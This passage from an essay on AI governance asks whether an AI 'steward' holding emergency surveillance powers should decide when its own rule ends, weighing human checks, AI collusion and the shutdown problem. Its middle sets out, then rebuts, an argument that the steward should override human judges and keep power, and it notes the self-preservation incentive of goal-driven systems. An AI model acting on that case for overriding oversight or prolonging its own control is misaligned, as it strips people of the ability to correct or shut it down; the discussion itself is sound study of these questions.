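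A separate judge needs its own instruments, for the reasons Krishna and Morgan give, and someone to enforce its rulings. If the judge is a second AI system strong enough to overpower the steward, people have to ask who could end that system's power. The two systems might also collude against everyone else.

It would be safer to separate the sensors from the use of force. Hayek gave the power to declare an emergency and the use of emergency powers to different bodies. Similarly, the steward could watch and warn while human police decided whether to break down the door. Bostrom's Panopticon, in which officers respond to what the software flags, works roughly like this. This arrangement is slower, and if the officers always follow the software's prompts, they are no more of a check than the ruler in *The Chancellor Trap*. But thousands of people could still refuse to act, so ordinary disobedience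 could end the steward's rule.

### The case for letting the steward decide

There is also a serious case for self-certification. Human assemblies, from the Reichstag to the US Congress, have a poor record of ending emergencies. A steward would have no seat to lose, no party, and no fear of prosecution after leaving office. It could weigh more evidence than any committee. Under the theorem of Garber and colleagues, if the steward shares people's goals and knows everything they know, the best arrangement gives it the whole decision.

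An AI that defers to people can also cause deaths. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that if a powerful AI system runs a city's electrical grid and defers to a single person who decides to shut it down, many people might suffer or die. *The Veto Variable* cites a related result by Milli and others that when people are not perfectly rational, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions.

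The weak point is the assumption that the steward can judge well whether the danger has passed, because nobody could check that judgement. A weather forecaster who is wrong finds out the next day, but a steward that wrongly prolongs its rule gets another quiet year, which looks like success. People could test its forecasts of other things, such as where the next smuggled shipment will turn up. A good record would be some evidence of good judgement, but little evidence that the steward weighs the costs of its own rule as people do. The steward's lack of human ambition does not settle the matter either, since any goal it can pursue only while running gives it a reason to keep running.

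An AI steward's speed is a good reason to let it act against an attack, but a much weaker reason to let it decide whether to stop. Schmitt's complaint that courts are slow also matters much less for that decision.

The objection from secrecy is harder to answer. To show that the danger persists, the steward might have to reveal how to make the weapon, and every person who learns this is a new risk. A small committee with security clearance, like the ones Ackerman proposed, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. However, the committee can get most of the evidence it needs without learning how to make the weapon. It can count the blocked attempts, question the people the police arrested, and check that the seized material exists.

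The strongest argument for letting the steward override human judges is that stopping too early may be irreversible. If the value of continuing when the danger is real rises from 10 to 100 in the off-switch example, and the other numbers stay the same, the steward should override any judge who errs more than about 2 per cent of the time. No parliament is that reliable. According to this argument, when civilisation is at stake, the steward should stay in power because people can always end its rule later but can't reverse a decision to end it.

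That last claim is true only if somebody can end the steward's rule later. If the steward is the sole judge and nobody can compel it, a mistaken decision to continue may be just as permanent. If the loss from needless rule is also set at 100, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. This is still a demanding standard, but an assembly that has its own inspectors and hears evidence from both sides might meet it. The calculation also assumes that the steward has the right goals. Anyone who doubts that should want the human check even if the judges fall short of the 10 per cent standard.

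The steward's word could still count when it declares the danger over, because it would then be giving up power, against any bias it has towards keeping it, like a Roman dictator who resigned early. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for this. Thornley's definition of the problem requires that a machine neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. The paper drops the ban on causing it, because a machine may be right to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The powers could lapse thirty days after the steward's declaration, which would give the assembly time to object if it suspected that attackers had fooled the steward's sensors. If the steward reported that the danger continued, its report would count only as evidence from an interested witness, and the powers would lapse on schedule unless people who had seen other evidence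 renewed them.
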